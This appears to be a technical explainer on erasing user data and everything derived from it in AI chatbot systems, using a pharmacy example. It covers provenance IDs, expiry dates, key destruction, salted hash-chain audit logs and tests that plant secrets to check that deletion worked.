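The basic remedy is to give a record and everything derived from it the same ID. When the pharmacy saves the customer's question, for example, it labels the message M-17 and attaches that ID to the embedding, the classifier score and anything else it computes from the message. To erase the message, its software looks up M-17 in every store and deletes the derived records. It deletes the message last so that it can try again if it crashes halfway through. Azure AI Search supports this for long documents, since each piece in the index can carry the ID of the document it came from.

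A record with several sources needs to store the ID of each one. AI agents often summarise many messages and then use the summaries to write other records. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot summarises a customer's 40 messages, one of which mentions lithium, and then writes a customer profile from the summary. The summary should list all 40 messages as its sources, and the profile should list the summary. Software can then follow these links from a deleted message to everything derived from it. Databases and file systems have long tracked the origins of data in this way, and *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) proposes doing the same for chatbot conversations.

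It is hard to tell which messages influenced a summary. Ameur and colleagues tried listing only three sources for each new record, the texts whose embeddings were closest to it, but this can miss a text that contributed a single detail. Their safer rule is to list everything that was in the model's prompt when it wrote the record. If neither the deleted message nor anything derived from it was in the prompt, every detail in the record came from the model or another message.

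Listing the whole prompt means erasing a lot. If a user deletes a random share p of their messages, a summary with f source messages survives only if none of its sources is among them. The probability of this is about

(1 − p)ᶠ

If each message has a 1% chance of being deleted, a summary of 4 messages survives 96% of the time, compared with 37% for a summary of 100. In tests on ten long conversations, deleting 1% of the messages erased 73.0% of the derived memories when the model summarised whole sessions. When the model worked on four messages at a time, deletion erased only 3.8% of them, and the model answered questions better. A service can regenerate lost summaries from the remaining messages, using one model call per affected session.

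### Expiry times

An expiry time deletes a record on a set date without anyone having to find it, so it also works for records that lack an ID. OpenAI's API lets developers set one for uploaded files, and Weaviate made expiry times for database entries generally available in version 1.36.

A derived record should inherit the earliest expiry date among its sources. If the pharmacy keeps messages for 30 days and its chatbot writes a summary on day 29 with a new 30-day limit, the customer's diagnosis can remain until day 59. If the pharmacy also keeps each backup for 35 days, a message deleted from the live database on day 30 could still be in a backup on day 65.

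### Destroying a key instead of the data

Backups are hard to edit, but encryption lets a service make part of a backup unreadable. The pharmacy can encrypt each customer's messages, embeddings and scores with that customer's own key, and keep the keys in a separate system. When a customer asks for erasure, the pharmacy destroys her key, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including those in backups.

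Chakraborttii and colleagues built a version of this for vector stores. It processed 500 deleted embeddings in 2.5 milliseconds, and their attack recovered nothing afterwards. However, the unreadable embeddings stayed in the graph, and searches found 90.4% of the ten best matches instead of all of them.

The method fails if a copy of the key survives. Chakraborttii and colleagues warn that someone could recover a deleted key from the free space in a database file, so they recommend keeping keys in separate, secure hardware. Destroying a key also doesn't protect embeddings that someone has already copied in readable form, so the pharmacy has to encrypt embeddings when it first stores them rather than waiting until the customer asks for deletion.

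One key per customer is enough to erase a whole account, but not to erase one message and keep the rest. Giving each message its own key doesn't solve this, because a summary of the message has a different key. Ameur and colleagues' system, Linera, computes each derived record's key from the keys of its parents. In simplified form, for a summary of two messages,

summary key = hash(key of message 1, key of message 2, summary's own secret)

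Without the first message's key, no one can compute the summary's key, or the key of a profile written from the summary. The service can therefore make these records unreadable without finding them. Linera derives all the keys from one master secret. To erase a message, it replaces the master secret with a version that can't be used to compute that message's key.

To test Linera, the researchers planted secrets in the ten conversations and had a 7-billion-weight model write memories from them. They deleted the messages that contained 71 of the secrets, then tried to recover those secrets using every file and the current keys. They recovered 70 after ordinary deletion, 67 when each record had its own key, and none with Linera. Linera can't erase a secret that the user repeated in another message, or one that someone copied out of the system before the deletion. It also leaves the links between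 records readable, so an attacker could still see how many records came from a deleted message.

### Storing less in the first place

A service has less to erase if it removes personal details before storing anything. It must remove them before computing the embedding, or the embedding will still reflect them. The pharmacy could let the model read the original question but send only "I take [MEDICINE] for [CONDITION]" to its log and vector store.

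Filters miss some details, so the more details a message contains, the more likely one is to remain. A filter that caught 98% of details would still leave at least one in about 10% of messages with five details, since 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90. Searching for exact strings works much worse on text that a model has rewritten. In one of Ameur and colleagues' tests, a small model copied the exact wording of 14 of 35 planted secrets into its memories but kept the topic of 22. An exact search would have missed at least 8 of those 22, or 36%.

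A score can sometimes replace an embedding. If the pharmacy stores embeddings only to count the customers who ask about drug interactions, it can score each message for that subject, save the rounded score and discard the embedding. Compressing the embedding is not a good alternative. When Chakraborttii and colleagues reduced each of the 768 numbers in an embedding to a single bit, the reconstructions still had a Rouge-L of 12.

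### An audit trail that survives erasure

An auditor has to know that nobody has secretly changed a log, even after the company has legitimately erased parts of it. A hash chain makes this possible. A hash function turns any text into a short code, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and finding another text with that hash is practically impossible. Each entry in the chain has a link that also depends on the link before it:

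link = hash(previous link, hash(content, salt))

The salt is a long random number, different for every entry. The chain stores the links and the inner, salted hashes. A separate database stores the contents and salts. To erase an entry, the company deletes its content and salt together and leaves the chain unchanged.

The example below uses simple arithmetic in place of a real hash function. Each link is the last three digits of the entry's salted hash plus 7 times the previous link. The salted hashes are invented, and the chain starts from 0.

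| Entry | Content, stored separately | Salted hash | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Question about opening hours | 412 | 412 |
| 2 | Question about lithium and ibuprofen | 358 | 242 |
| 3 | Question about a parcel | 907 | 601 |

The pharmacy gives the last link, 601, to its auditor. When the customer asks for erasure, the pharmacy deletes the content and salt of entry 2. The auditor can still compute the links from the hashes 412, 358 and 907, and gets 601. If the pharmacy had changed the second hash to 359, the last two links would be 243 and 608, and the auditor would notice the mismatch. The auditor needs an independent copy of the last link because the pharmacy could otherwise change an entry and recompute the rest of the chain.

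After the erasure, the chain still proves that an entry existed between the first and the third, but not what it contained. A dishonest company could therefore use erasure to destroy evidence. To make this harder, companies should log each erasure as a new entry with the date, the reason and the number of the erased entry, but without the customer's name.

Without a salt, someone could recover a short message from its hash by guessing. Suppose the chain contained a plain hash of "I take lithium for bipolar disorder. Can I use ibuprofen for my knee?" An attacker who expected a sentence of this form could try 2,000 medicines, 500 conditions, 20 painkillers and 50 body parts, or a billion combinations. A modern graphics processor can compute billions of hashes a second, so it would find the match almost immediately.

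A random 128-bit salt multiplies the number of guesses an attacker needs by 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸. But if a copy of the salt survives in a backup, the attacker again needs only a billion guesses. The pharmacy can prevent this by encrypting the content and salt with the customer's key, so that destroying the key makes the backup copies unreadable too.

### Testing a deletion

A company can check whether its deletion works by planting known strings and trying to recover them afterwards. For the pharmacy, the test could go like this:

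1. Create a test customer and send messages that mention an invented medicine whose name appears nowhere else.
2. Wait until the system has produced embeddings, summaries, logs and at least one backup.
3. Request deletion in the same way a real customer would.
4. Search all the remaining files for the name, including index files, free database space and a restored backup.
5. Extract any remaining embeddings, try to invert them, and ask the chatbot about the customer's medicine.
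6. Do the same for a control customer who never mentioned the medicine.

Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on AI agents in *AfterDeleteBench*. For each invented secret, they gave one agent a message containing it, stored a summary and deleted the message. A matching control agent never received the secret. With one direct question, they recovered about two thirds of the secrets from the agents that had received them and none from the controls. The summaries repeated the messages word for word, so the rate might be lower in services whose summaries leave details out.

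In another experiment, the agents' memories contained the parts of each secret but not the complete string, so a search for that string would have found nothing. The rule for combining the parts was public, and three models reconstructed 62% to 99% of the secrets exactly. When the researchers used recorded links to delete or rebuild every summary that drew on the deleted message, they recovered no secrets. Their benchmark had a complete record of these links, which a real service might lack.

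The control is necessary because models invent plausible details. When Chakraborttii and colleagues ran vec2text on 200 random vectors, 42% of the outputs contained a person's name, but none matched a real surname in the test data. Scoring can also miss a leak. Some of Saleh and colleagues' agents revealed the secret in a format that the scoring program wasn't written to handle, so it counted those replies as failures. Testers should search the raw replies as well.

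### What could replace each record

If erasing a record would leave an auditor with too little information, the service can often keep a less revealing substitute. It has to create the substitute before erasing the original, and the substitute needs an expiry date too, since it may still be personal data.

| Record | What an auditor loses if the service erases it | Least revealing substitute |
|---|---|---|
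| Raw text | The ability to investigate new questions or check old scores | Date, category and salted hash; redacted text only for flagged conversations |
| Embedding | The ability to find similar messages | A topic label from a short fixed list |
| KV cache | Nothing, if the text and model weights remain | Number of cached tokens and time of deletion |
| Activations | The ability to run a new probe, unless the text and weights remain | A few rounded probe scores, with the model and probe versions |
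| Expert selections | Evidence of how the model divided its work | Daily totals for each expert |
| Reasoning trace | Evidence of why an agent acted | A redacted list of the agent's actions and the monitor's verdict |
| Summary or profile | Evidence of what the system remembered about a user | Date, salted hash and IDs of its sources |
| Classifier score | Evidence that the company had a warning | A yes-or-no flag with the date; monthly totals once no case depends on it |
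| Backup | The ability to restore lost records | A backup encrypted with a separate key for each user |
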